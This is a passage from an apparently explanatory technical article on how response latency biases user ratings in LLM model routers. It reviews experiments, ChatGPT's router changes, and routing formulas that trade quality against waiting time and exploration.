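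The competence question covered whether the character was "reliable, competent, and interactive". A slow character is less interactive whatever it says, so part of the lower score may accurately reflect its speed rather than a misjudgement of its answers. The general impression and the choice of favourites don't specifically measure answer quality, but a thumbs-down doesn't either.

Tan and colleagues cite a 2014 web search study by Arapakis, Bai and Cambazoglu in which users favoured the page that loaded faster even when the content was identical. This result also fits the idea that contrast matters.

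Besides contrast, the use of speech in one experiment and text in the other could also explain their different results. Maslych and colleagues note that silences of more than four seconds disrupt spoken conversation, while people who type to an assistant are used to pauses. A typical model router serves text, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, at mixed speeds, as in Maslych and colleagues'. Neither group tested that combination, so we can't safely assume that even the direction of the effect would carry over from either experiment.

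### Averages that hide opposite effects

Whether waiting raises or lowers ratings can also depend on who is waiting. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had 202 people recruited from a student pool ask a chatbot for a better mobile phone plan. The chatbot followed the same dialogue for everyone but replied either almost instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Participants then rated its social presence, or how much the exchange felt like contact with a person, from 1 to 7.

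| Participants | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| Everyone | 3.71 | 3.76 |

The delay raised the ratings of newcomers and lowered those of experienced users by nearly as much, so an analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it made no difference. Gnewuch and colleagues explain this by saying that newcomers expect a chatbot to reply at a human pace, while experienced users expect an immediate reply. However, the study did not assign participants their level of experience, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible. The participants also rated social presence, which is quite different from answer quality.

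Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, tested much longer delays. For five days, 160 people in Taiwan chatted with companion chatbots that replied either instantly or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. Young adults' satisfaction was 4.11 out of 7 with instant replies and 3.29 with delayed ones. For adults aged 56 to 81, it was 3.89 with instant replies and 4.20 with delayed ones.

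Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer the delay, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that young adults dislike it. The older group's gain of 0.31 is only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it, whereas the young group's loss of 0.82 is about three standard errors. The paper also defines "instant" inconsistently, as about 3 seconds in one place and 0.1 seconds in another. Still, the result for young adults shows that long delays can lower satisfaction in text chat too, at least with a companion chatbot, where the messages are social and nobody expects a carefully worked answer.

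These two experiments give operators a reason to break results down by type of user. An average effect near zero may combine two real effects that cancel out, and that average would shift if the product's mix of users changed.

### Votes that go missing

A long wait can also stop people from giving any feedback. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the same name for a popular code editor. While a developer writes, the extension offers two completions from different models. The developer can accept one with a keystroke, which counts as a vote, or ignore both and keep typing. In three months, the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions.

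The longer a pair of completions took to arrive, the less likely developers were to accept either, probably because a developer who has already typed the line no longer needs the suggestion. However, Chi and colleagues did not set the delays at random, and slow pairs may also have come from harder or longer code, where the suggestions were worse. The figures therefore don't show how much of the drop in votes was caused by waiting.

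To get more votes, Chi and colleagues made the tool favour pairs of models predicted to answer quickly. The median wait fell from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. They limited how strongly the tool could favour fast pairs, and every model still received at least 2,000 votes. Without such a limit, a system that favours fast models to get more feedback would learn little about its slow ones.

A missing vote is less harmful in Copilot Arena than in an ordinary router, which shows one answer at a time. When a developer ignores a slow pair in Copilot Arena, both models lose a possible vote, so neither gets an advantage over the other. In an ordinary router, only the slow model loses ratings, which can lower its average.

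### Showing both answers at the same moment

Copilot Arena hides the faster completion until the slower one is ready, then shows developers both at once, so neither model gains an advantage by being faster. It also randomizes which model's completion goes on top, which proved necessary because developers picked the top one 86% of the time.

Chi and colleagues say they analyse latency in their section on user preferences, but the result is in an appendix. They added the differences in latency and length between the two completions to their model of the votes. The coefficient for latency was −0.17, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.00, so developers leaned slightly towards the faster completion. The adjustment barely changed the leaderboard's tiers.

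Developers could not see which completion had been ready first, so impatience with the slower one cannot explain this preference, and an operator would be wrong to read the −0.17 coefficient as a measure of users' impatience. A more likely explanation is that a model tends to take longer on completions it gets wrong. If so, the coefficient is a real example of the overlap between slow answers and bad answers that makes ordinary ratings so hard to correct.

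The same caution applies to an early analysis by Arena, the leaderboard site that hosts the tool. Arena reported in a 2024 blog post that people did not necessarily prefer faster models, and suggested that this may be partly because the tool only generates code once the user has paused. But the tool displayed the models' code simultaneously, so voters could not tell which model was faster. The votes are therefore some evidence about whether fast models write worse code, but very little about how people feel about waiting.

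Showing both models' answers at the same time lets a router's operator compare them without latency bias. Suppose that users of the two-model example see F's and S's answers together after 20 seconds and, when only one is useful, vote for it. If the models' successes are independent, S alone is useful in 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% of cases and F alone in 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%. S then wins 32 of every 44 votes, or 73%. To measure the bias as well, the operator could show each answer as it arrives for a random half of the pairs. The difference in S's vote share between the two halves would be the effect of letting users see which model was faster.

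This method makes every user wait for the slower model. It also suits some products better than others, because someone who asks one question may not want to read two replies.

### Holding back answers at random

An operator who shows only one answer at a time can run an experiment like Tan and colleagues' on live requests. Before any model answers, the software picks a small share of requests at random and holds their answers until a set time has passed. Because the software chooses these requests at random, any difference between their ratings and those of other requests comes from the wait, apart from sampling error.

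In the two-model example, the operator holds back some of F's answers by 18 seconds so that they arrive after 20, as S's do:

| Model | Wait | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| F | 2 s | 0.60 |
| F, held back | 20 s | 0.33 |
| S | 20 s | 0.53 |

F's rate falls by 0.27 over 18 seconds, a penalty of 0.015 per second that ordinary ratings could not reveal. At equal waits, S's rate is 0.53 − 0.33 = 0.20 higher than F's, which is the true difference in quality. The comparison is valid only if both models receive the same mix of requests, so the operator should also choose between them at random in this part of the traffic.

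A model that reasons before it writes shows its first word late and then produces text at a normal pace, so the operator should delay F's first word and then show the rest at S's pace. Users should also see the same thing while they wait for either model. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." raised users' trust. If only S displays such a message, the comparison mixes the effect of the message with the effect of answer quality.

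Testing only two delays may not be enough. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, usefulness ratings were highest at 9 seconds, so an operator who tried only 2 and 20 seconds could find little difference and miss the peak. Adding one or two intermediate delays shows whether a straight-line penalty describes the ratings reasonably well.

The operator also has to decide whether to draw the delay once for each user or separately for each conversation. Drawing it once per user repeats Tan and colleagues' design and measures how people react to a product that is always slow. Drawing it for each conversation is closer to what a router's users experience, because they meet a mixture of speeds. However, ratings from the same person tend to be similar, and the standard error has to account for this.

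The analysis should compare requests by the delay the software assigned, even when the network made the real wait somewhat longer. Tan and colleagues instead excluded 63 people whose typical wait exceeded the assigned one by more than 20%. That margin is 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so a slow connection could more easily exclude someone from the 2-second group. The final groups had 79, 80 and 81 people, but similar sizes don't guarantee that the same kinds of people remained in each.

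Finally, the router should not learn from the ratings of the held-back answers. The operator's added delay lowers those ratings, so including them in F's running average would make F look worse than it is.

### Whether waiting costs every model the same

The equal-wait comparison can mislead if a 20-second wait lowers one model's ratings more than the other's. Suppose that S writes long, visibly careful answers, so users mind the wait less and it lowers S's rating by only 0.05. S's quality is then 0.58, since its rating after the wait is 0.53, and F is the better model at 0.60. The held-back answers would still show S ahead by 0.20.

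Such forgiveness is plausible. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, about 14% of the people who commented on the delay said that the wait was acceptable if the answer was good. Arena's early data contain a comparable case involving screen position rather than waiting time, in which a bias unrelated to the answers affected some models more than others. In the top position, users accepted completions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash about equally often, 86.7% and 85% of the time. In the bottom position, they accepted Sonnet's 23.4% of the time and Gemini Flash's only 12.8%.

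Even when users treat both models alike, "the same cost" can mean different things. The wait might take the same number of percentage points from each model, the same share of its thumbs-up, or the same proportion of its odds, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. The operator knows that F drops from 0.60 to 0.33 and that S stands at 0.53 after 20 seconds. The estimate of S's quality depends on the rule:

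| What the wait takes from each model | Estimated quality of S | Estimated lead over F |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of points | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The same share of thumbs-up | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| The same proportion of the odds | 0.77 | 0.17 |

S is ahead under all three rules. An operator who only needs to know which model is better can therefore rely on a weaker assumption than one who needs to know how much better it is.

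The most direct test is to show S's answers quickly. The operator can't speed S up, but can generate its answers to frequently repeated questions in advance and display a random share of them after 2 seconds. If S is rated 0.80 at 2 seconds and 0.53 at 20, the wait lowers its rating by 0.27, the same as for F. If S is rated only 0.58 at 2 seconds, the wait lowers its rating by just 0.05, so users mark S down less for waiting, and F is the better model. For these questions, the operator can compare the two models at 2 seconds without assuming anything about longer waits. But frequently repeated questions are probably easier than the rest, so the result may not hold for hard requests.

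If the operator can't prepare answers in advance, it can delay both models' answers by another 10 seconds. In the example, F would drop from 0.33 to 0.18 and S from 0.53 to 0.38. Equal drops support the assumption, but only for waits between 20 and 30 seconds. Waiting might still affect the two models' ratings differently over the first 20 seconds.

Either test needs more data than measuring the penalty itself, because it compares one drop with another. If F and S are each shown at 2 and 20 seconds, there are four groups. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two drops, at two standard errors, takes about 1,400 ratings in each group.

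### Counting the users who say nothing

Selective silence, which put S behind F in the earlier example, can distort this experiment too. Suppose that F's held-back answers draw ratings at the rates that S's did there, from 2% of users with a useful answer and 6% of those with a useless one, while 4% of all users rate F's prompt answers. For 10,000 requests in each row, the counts are:

| Case | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No rating | Average |
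|---|---|---|---|---|
| F at 2 s | 240 | 160 | 9,600 | 0.60 |
| F at 20 s, users mark late answers down | 132 | 268 | 9,600 | 0.33 |
| F at 20 s, satisfied users fall silent | 120 | 240 | 9,640 | 0.33 |

The bottom two rows have the same average, and nearly the same share of users leave a rating (4% and 3.6%). A router that uses averages would treat the two cases alike. An operator who glanced at the response rate would too, because the extra complaints nearly make up for the missing praise and keep the rate roughly stable.

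The operator can tell the two explanations apart by asking a random sample of users at each delay whether the answer was useful, and making the question easy enough that most of them reply. If 60% say yes at both delays, the wait changed who volunteers a rating but not what users think of the answers. If the figure drops to 33% at 20 seconds, users judge the late answers more harshly.

Some users leave before a late answer appears. Those who stay are more patient, so their ratings can understate how much the wait annoys users overall. The operator should record every departure along with the assigned delay, and report thumbs-up, thumbs-down, silence and departures as shares of all requests in the group, because an average of the remaining ratings omits the people who left.

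### What the delays cost users

The experiment deliberately makes the product worse for some users. In the example, 100 ratings of F at each delay are enough to put the drop of 0.27 about four standard errors from zero. If 5% of users leave a rating, the operator has to hold back 2,000 answers for 18 seconds each, a total of 10 hours of waiting. If F's rate dropped by only 0.05, the operator would need about 780 ratings at each delay to put that drop two standard errors from zero, which means 15,600 held-back answers and 78 hours of waiting. Asking a sample of users directly, as above, would require fewer held-back answers because more of those users would reply.

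The experiment should exclude some requests. Tan and colleagues warn that even small artificial waits could be risky in health care, finance and safety. Leaving out urgent requests protects the people who make them, but these people probably also mind waiting most. The penalty measured on the remaining traffic is therefore likely to be too low for the product as a whole.

The experiment also raises a question of honesty, because users often take a delay as a sign that the AI is thinking, and here it is not. Tan and colleagues recommend being open about deliberate delays or giving users control over them. Labeling each delayed answer would spoil the measurement, since people would judge it differently. A general notice that the product sometimes tests response times, with a way to opt out, tells users about the practice without revealing which answers it affects. People who opt out may be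 less patient than those who stay, so the operator should count them too.

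## Deciding how much speed should count

An operator who has delayed some answers at random can roughly estimate how much each second of waiting lowers a rating, but still has to decide whether to remove that penalty. The penalty biases the rating as a measure of answer quality. Users may well want quick answers, though, and in that case the rating fairly reflects their satisfaction.

### Bias or preference

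The argument for removing the penalty is that the router uses ratings as evidence of answer quality, so any other influence on them is an error, however sincere the users are. In the two-model example, that error means 200 fewer useful answers per 1,000 requests, and no user agreed to give those up to save 18 seconds.

The argument for keeping the penalty is that waiting uses up people's time, and they know better than the operator what their time is worth. Removing the penalty is also a decision about speed, because it gives waiting time a weight of zero. A model that gave one additional useful answer per thousand requests would then be the best choice for every request, even if it took an hour to reply.

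For most products, then, speed should count for something, but the ratings don't necessarily show how much. Users rate an answer moments after the wait, when the annoyance is fresh and before they have acted on the answer, so they may penalize the wait more than they would a day later. Waiting can also change ratings in ways that don't reflect users' preferences. When Tan and colleagues' participants rated delayed answers as more thoughtful, they were probably misjudging the text, since the same model wrote all the answers and few people want a delay for its own sake. And users can weigh speed against quality only if they can tell how good the answer is.

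### Quick lookups and hidden errors

A TechRadar writer who gets distracted after waiting more than 10 seconds for anything online would ask ChatGPT's fast mode for the average flight speed of a jumbo jet, and its slower reasoning mode how long high memory prices will last. That seems sensible, because a fast model is nearly always right about a simple fact, so a slower one can improve the answer very little. If F answered 97% of such questions correctly and S answered 98%, sending 100 of them to S would produce one more correct answer and add 30 minutes of waiting. On the requests in the two-model example, where S leads by 20 points, each additional useful answer adds only 90 seconds of waiting.

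Medical and coding answers are different because users notice every second of the wait but often can't see the errors. A wrong drug dose can look as plausible as the right one, and a program can run correctly today and fail next month on an unusual input.

Suppose that users recognise only one in four useless answers and give the rest a thumbs-up. F's rating before any penalty for waiting is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90, and S's is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95, so S leads by 0.05 instead of the true 0.20. Suppose also that these users mark answers down by 0.005 per second, and that they would still endorse this penalty after thinking it over. S's rating drops by 0.09 to 0.86, and F wins. If the users had recognised every error, S would have won by 0.71 to 0.60. Their preference for speed is reasonable, but it leads to the wrong choice because the ratings reflect the whole wait and only a quarter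 of the errors.

The person who waits may also not be the one harmed by a mistake. For example, a faster model might save a developer 18 seconds but introduce a bug that affects the developer's customers.

An operator could keep the penalty for waiting on requests where users can check the answer quickly or where the models hardly differ, and measure quality separately for the rest. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports one such measurement, an internal evaluation on financial, medical and legal prompts. Responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. The evaluation compares two generations of models and gives no underlying error rates, so it doesn't show how much a longer wait improves accuracy, but it does count errors that a user might never report. Sorting the requests is harder, because a question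 about the maximum dose of a common painkiller looks like a simple lookup even though a wrong answer could cause harm.

### ChatGPT's router and its rollback

ChatGPT is the largest product whose maker has had to decide in public how much speed should count. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often people preferred a response, and measured correctness.

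Measured correctness presumably came from checked answers, so users' impatience wouldn't affect it. Latency can bias the signals from users, including switches between models. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each signal.

The signals from the first weeks were probably hard to interpret for other reasons too. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users resented what they saw as a loss of control, and some missed older models they had treated as friends or therapists. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the previous main model, for some paying users and said it had fixed routing faults. A user who left GPT-5 for GPT-4o that month may have been reacting to the new model's personality, a routing fault or the wait.

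According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after the launch that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. OpenAI gave its reason as "to maximize choice" in the release note of 11 December 2025, which Gizmodo quotes. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

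WIRED first reported the story, which The Decoder summarises. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. The router had also been sending conversations that showed signs of distress to models designed for them. OpenAI justified dropping this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks.

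If wanting speed is a legitimate preference, OpenAI was right to stop giving people slower answers once it found that they didn't want them. The Decoder disagrees and argues that OpenAI should have educated its users instead. Its reason is that other products have taught people that faster means better, which is often false of AI.

The public evidence can't show which reading is right. OpenAI published no comparison of free users' answers with and without the router, so outsiders can't tell how much quality those users lost. The number of daily users doesn't measure quality, since people may stay away because a good answer was slow, or come back because a fast answer was wrong and they need to correct it.

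OpenAI may also have wanted to save money. Reasoning costs more to run, and free users were using at least seven times as much of it as before. OpenAI kept the router for the subscribers who paid most, which fits a cost motive, though those subscribers may also have harder questions and more patience. The claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source, and even if it is correct, the router's faults and users' resentment over losing control could explain part of the drop.

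Reasoning use rose while the router was choosing models, and OpenAI's managers then decided in favour of speed, so the episode also isn't an example of a router that learned to prefer a fast, weak model. According to WIRED's reporting, the managers based their decision on daily use and user feedback, which can reflect both waiting time and quality, just as ratings do.

### How ChatGPT selects models now

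During 2026, OpenAI gradually gave users the choice. The Decoder reported that a redesigned menu offered Instant, Thinking and Pro, and that the automatic function had moved to a settings page. In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to set how much thought goes into each answer, and gave free users a Think button. It also began using a single model for both quick and deep answers on the Plus and Pro plans, so in ordinary use those subscribers now choose how long one model works on a question.

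OpenAI's help pages from late 2026 describe a different arrangement for each kind of plan. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* covers personal plans, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* covers small organisations, and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* covers large organisations and universities.

| Plan | How ChatGPT decides how long to think |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | A fast default, with a Think option for harder questions |
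| Plus and Pro | The user picks a level, from Instant upwards |
| Business | The user picks a level, but ChatGPT can add reasoning to Instant; a setting controls this |
| Enterprise and Edu | The user picks a level; Instant no longer switches to more thinking, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing |

On the Enterprise and Edu plans, older models may also still route requests automatically for safety and personal finance features. Users may not recognise a bad answer about medicine, safety or finance, so it makes sense to keep automatic selection there, although OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason.

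A thinking level that the user picks in advance is better evidence of a preference for speed than a rating, because the user sets it for a particular request before any annoyance has built up. But the level users pick depends heavily on the default. The Decoder notes that most users don't know that ChatGPT has different models, and that those who do often can't tell which one suits their question. Before the router, under 1% of free users' activity involved reasoning, and this lack of knowledge could explain that figure as well as impatience could.

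OpenAI has also made it harder to say when the wait ends. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since 7 October GPT-6 can begin answering while it continues to think, and then add further findings. Users who start reading after two seconds may not mind that the full answer takes twenty, but they may also rate it, or leave, before the best part arrives.

### Putting a price on a second

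An operator who keeps a router can write the price of waiting into its objective instead of leaving it to users' irritation. Wei and colleagues did this for money in BaRP, the router they trained on partly hidden benchmark results. Its reward for each request is:

reward = w_q × quality − w_c × cost

The two weights add up to 1. Cost is measured as a fraction of a cap that the designer sets, and anything above the cap counts as 1. During training, Wei and colleagues drew the weights at random for each request and fed them to the router along with the prompt. A single router therefore learned to handle every combination of weights, so an operator can change them between requests without retraining. Raising the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the average cost by about 80%, and scores gradually fell too.

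BaRP penalizes only monetary cost, and Wei and colleagues leave latency to future work. The formula would accept waiting time in place of cost, but the weights are easy to misread. In the two-model example, with a cap of 20 seconds and weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on waiting, the router picks F by 0.46 to 0.44, even though these weights seem to put quality first. Dividing the formula by the quality weight gives an effective penalty of 0.2 / 0.8 / 20 = 0.0125 per second, and any penalty above about 0.011 puts F ahead.

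A penalty for waiting is easier to judge when it is stated as the number of useful answers the operator would give up to save time. A penalty of 0.005 per second means that the operator would give up 5 useful answers in 1,000 to save every user one second, or 90 in 1,000 to save them 18 seconds. S provides 200 more useful answers per 1,000 than F, so it is worth the wait at that penalty. A doctor, a developer or a product manager can debate the loss of 90 answers in 1,000 more easily than a weight of 0.2.

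### Dividing by the wait

Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, object to subtracting latency from quality at all. Their router chooses among interchangeable providers of a tool, such as several web search services, for an AI agent. Subtracting latency lets a provider's speed make up for poor answers. With a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0.6 on latency, a nearly useless provider that responds instantly and has a quality of 0.1 scores 0.04, while a provider with a quality of 0.65 and the maximum latency scores −0.34.

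Their router, LQM-ContextRoute, divides quality by a measure of the time used:

score = quality / (1 + latency / L)

L is a latency budget that the operator sets. A call that takes time L scores half its quality, because it counts as using twice the service time of an instant call. An answer with zero quality scores zero at any speed. If L equals the slower provider's latency, the better provider now ranks first, with a score of about 0.33 against 0.10.

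Chu and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Three providers answered 64%, 52% and 12% correctly, and the least accurate was a fast search service. A learning router that subtracted latency tended to choose the search service and got between 41% and 46% right, depending on how the load on the providers varied. LQM-ContextRoute got between 58% and 63%. Always using the most accurate provider was slightly more accurate than LQM-ContextRoute, but only 70% of its calls finished within 1.5 seconds, compared with 90% for LQM-ContextRoute.

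Much of that gap came from a poor choice of weights. Chu and colleagues tried several weights for a router that subtracted latency and also considered each question's content. The best version, which gave quality a weight of 0.9, reached 58.9%, compared with 59.8% for LQM-ContextRoute in the same test, at almost the same average latency. They prove that subtraction with any fixed weights will rank some possible pair of providers wrongly. But for a given set of providers, an operator who tunes the weights loses little by subtracting. Dividing helps mainly because a badly chosen setting does less damage.

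Division also builds in a penalty for waiting. In the two-model example with L at 20 seconds, F scores 0.60/1.1, or 0.55, and S scores 0.80/2, or 0.40. S scores higher only if L is above 52 seconds. The formula avoids nearly worthless answers but can still give up 20 points of quality for speed.

Its rationale also suits some requests better than others. Chu and colleagues treat a provider as a machine that turns service time into quality, and look for the highest long-run rate of quality per minute. This makes sense for an agent that makes hundreds of searches and can spend any time saved on more of them. A person with one question about a drug interaction gains nothing from a high rate. The scale from 0 to 1 also can't score a wrong answer below a useless one, although a wrong medical answer can be worse than none.

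Chu and colleagues' formula is a proxy for maximising quality while keeping the average wait within a limit, a goal that an operator could adopt directly. With a limit of 11 seconds, the router in the two-model example could send half its requests to each model, for a quality of 0.70. If it could identify the half of requests on which S's lead is largest and sent those to S, quality would exceed 0.70 with the same average wait.

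### Arena's two versions of Max

Arena's published scores for two versions of its router, Max, show the trade-off. The base version picks the strongest model for each prompt and scored 1500 on Arena's leaderboard. The latency-aware version scored 1495, and its first word appeared more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model's. Arena made the latency-aware version the default for ordinary chat.

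A difference of five points is tiny. On the usual scale for such scores, the base version would win about 50.7% of votes against the faster one. But Arena compares the faster version's wait with that of the next-best model, not its own base version, so these figures don't show how many seconds users save by giving up the five points. The scores also measure what voters prefer, and voters can miss the same errors as anyone else.

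In a later version of Max, Arena set the balance between speed and strength separately for each kind of task. It put more emphasis on strength for edits to a single image and more on speed for edits that combine several images, where Max ranked second but was 22 seconds faster than the top model. Arena also changed what it counts as the wait. For text, it uses the time to the first word, since people can read while the rest appears. For code that builds a web page, it uses the time to the finished result, because users see nothing until then.

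A router that sends each request to a model suited to it can improve both speed and quality before it has to trade one for the other. On questions about images, Max scored 3 points higher than the best single model and was more than 20 seconds faster. It sent 62% of prompts to one model, and Arena attributes a gain of 12 points to the other 38%.

### Charging twice for the same wait

All these formulas assume that the quality figure doesn't already include a penalty for waiting. If an operator uses ratings as the quality figure, it probably does include one, and the router then penalizes the wait twice.

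Suppose that users in the two-model example mark answers down by 0.008 for each second beyond the first two, a milder penalty than before. The operator has separately decided that the penalty should be 0.005 per second. Over 18 seconds, the users' penalty comes to 0.144 and the operator's to 0.09.

| What the router compares | F | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 0.60 | 0.656 | S |
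| Quality minus the operator's charge | 0.60 | 0.71 | S |
| Ratings minus the operator's charge | 0.60 | 0.566 | F |

S wins under both the users' penalty for waiting, 0.008 per second, and the operator's, 0.005. It loses only when the router adds the two, because the total, 0.013, exceeds the 0.011 at which the ranking flips. Neither the users nor the operator wanted that result. The mistake is easy to make because each part of the formula looks reasonable, and an operator who checked the settings would find the intended penalty of 0.005.

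Dividing by the wait doesn't avoid the problem. When L is 60 seconds and the scores are calculated from true quality, S beats F by 0.60 to 0.58. If S's rating of 0.656 is used instead of its true quality, its score drops to 0.49 and F wins.

BaRP avoids this error because its quality scores come from benchmarks. LQM-ContextRoute also avoids it in Chu and colleagues' experiments, because the responses were judged by a small language model, which had no reason to mark down late answers. But Chu and colleagues also list an earlier system, by Chadderwala, that learns from user feedback and subtracts latency from the reward. If its users mark answers down because they dislike waiting, the system penalizes latency twice. Subtracting a model's price is less risky, because users who don't pay per request have no reason to mark an answer down for being expensive.

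An operator who wants to use ratings and also penalize waiting has to add back the users' penalty before subtracting their own penalty. Here that means adding 0.008 per second and subtracting 0.005, which raises S from 0.656 to the correct 0.71. The estimate of the users' penalty can be rough, but it can't come from the ratings alone. S is ahead as long as the operator adds back at least 0.002 per second, a quarter of the true figure.

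## Forced exploration: what it repairs and what it cannot

Whatever weight an operator gives to each second of waiting, a router learns nothing about a model it never uses. Forced exploration fixes that by sending a fixed share of requests to models the router would not have chosen. This brings back a good model that the router dropped after a few unlucky ratings. If the model's ratings are low because users had to wait for it, forced exploration only collects more low ratings.

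### A good model lost to bad luck

Suppose users in the two-model example don't mind waiting, so F gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time and S gets one 80% of the time. A greedy router tries each model once and then always picks the one with the higher average. If F's first answer gets a thumbs-up and S's gets a thumbs-down, the router never tries S again, because S's average stays at 0 and F's always stays above 0. That happens in 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% of runs. Other openings can also shut S out. For example, if both first answers get a thumbs-down and the router breaks ties at random, the first model to get a thumbs-up receives all later traffic. That model is F in another 3% of runs.

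More trials at the start make this early lock-in rarer but don't eliminate it. If the router begins with five requests to each model, S fails all five in only 0.03% of runs. But even if two of its five answers get a thumbs-up, S's average is only 0.40, and F's average will probably stay above that for good. With such cases included, the router still abandons S in at least 3.7% of runs.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first general proof that a greedy rule fails in this way. It also shows why the upper confidence bound rule needs such a large uncertainty bonus. The bonus in the formula given earlier, √(2 ln t / n), contains the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it slowly grows for a model that the router has stopped using. If an operator replaced the logarithm with a fixed number to reduce exploration, lock-in could happen again. A larger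 fixed number would make lock-in less likely but could never rule it out.

Dropping a model after bad luck also biases its recorded average downward. Suppose a router gives S one request, and a second only if the first gets a thumbs-up. S's recorded average is then 0 in 20% of runs, 0.5 in 16% and 1 in 64%. The mean across runs is 0.72, below S's true rate of 0.80, because the router stops collecting ratings when they are too low. Nie, Tian, Taylor and Zou analysed this negative bias in a 2018 paper, which *Algorithms for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (2021) cites. The 2021 paper combines uniform random assignment with reward maximisation, and forced exploration is a simple version of that combination.

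Forced exploration ends lock-in because S keeps getting ratings however low its average is. If 5% of requests go to S and 5% of users leave a rating, S gets a new rating about once every 400 requests. After one early thumbs-down, two thumbs-up would raise its average to 0.67, above F's 0.60. If S gets another thumbs-down by chance, further ratings will correct its average.

### The wait survives exploration

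With the penalty for waiting restored, S gets a thumbs-up only 53% of the time. A greedy router that tries each model once settles on S by luck in at least 0.53 × 0.40 = 21% of runs, those in which S's first answer gets a thumbs-up and F's doesn't. Users in those runs get the better model because the router has too little data to detect that they rate it below F. With thorough exploration, the router measures both thumbs-up rates accurately, 0.60 for F and 0.53 for S, and settles on F practically every time.

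| Router | Users don't mind waiting | Users mark S down for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one trial of each model | Abandons S in at least 12% of runs | Settles on S in at least 21% of runs |
| 5% forced exploration, after many ratings | Prefers S; quality 0.79 | Prefers F; quality 0.61 |

The two columns show different kinds of fault. Early lock-in is a sampling fault because the router has too few ratings of S. Latency bias makes the ratings of S too low on average, which is a measurement fault that the router can't correct by averaging more ratings.

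A router that prefers F and explores S with 5% of requests gives slightly better answers than one that always uses F, with an average quality of 0.61 instead of 0.60. However, its average rating is slightly lower, at 0.5965 instead of 0.600. An operator who judges exploration by ratings would conclude that it makes the router worse and stop it.

More trials of S can't solve the identification problem, because they don't show how much of S's low average rating comes from the wait. Exploration therefore helps against latency bias only if someone checks the explored answers independently of the ratings, or if the operator randomises their delays. It is still a useful first step towards either remedy, because a router that sends every query to F produces no answers from S to check or delay.

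### What 5% of the traffic buys

Exploration takes many requests, mainly because few users leave ratings. If a router uses 5% of 100,000 requests for exploration and 5% of users leave a rating, the 5,000 trials yield only 250 ratings.

If the router correctly prefers S, sending 5% of 100,000 requests to F lowers average quality from 0.80 to 0.79. That means 1,000 fewer useful answers, or four lost for every rating gained. If the router prefers F and explores S, 5,000 users each wait 18 seconds longer, a total of 25 hours.

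How useful 250 ratings are depends on the size of S's lead and on whether users mark S down for the wait. If users didn't mind waiting, S's lead of 0.20 would be nearly eight standard errors above zero, which is more than enough, but a lead of 0.05 would be only about 1.6 standard errors above zero. When users do mark S down for the wait, F's false lead is about 6.8 standard errors above zero after a million requests, and users have spent 250 hours waiting.

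The more models and types of request the router must learn about, the fewer ratings it has for each combination. With seven types of request, as in LiteLLM's adaptive router, and five rarely used models, 250 ratings come to about seven per combination, enough to detect only a very large difference.

An operator can collect more ratings from the same 5,000 trials by asking those users directly. If 30% replied, the trials would produce 1,500 ratings instead of 250. But the operator would also have to ask a random sample of the preferred model's users in the same way, because people who give a rating when asked may judge differently from those who volunteer one.

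### Which requests to explore

Exploring a fixed share of requests causes the same loss for as long as the router runs. With a shrinking share, the loss keeps falling, which suits a service whose models and users never change. But if S improves after a year, a router that now explores very little will take a long time to detect the change. At the setting used in Woisetschläger and colleagues' experiments, the router's random share is down to about 0.3% by the millionth request. If 5% of users leave a rating, the router then gets one rating of a randomly routed request in about every 6,300 requests, across all its models.

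A minimum share for every model prevents the router from concentrating its exploration on a few models, but it also limits how many trials each one gets. If five models split 5% of 100,000 requests equally, each gets 1,000 trials and about 50 ratings.

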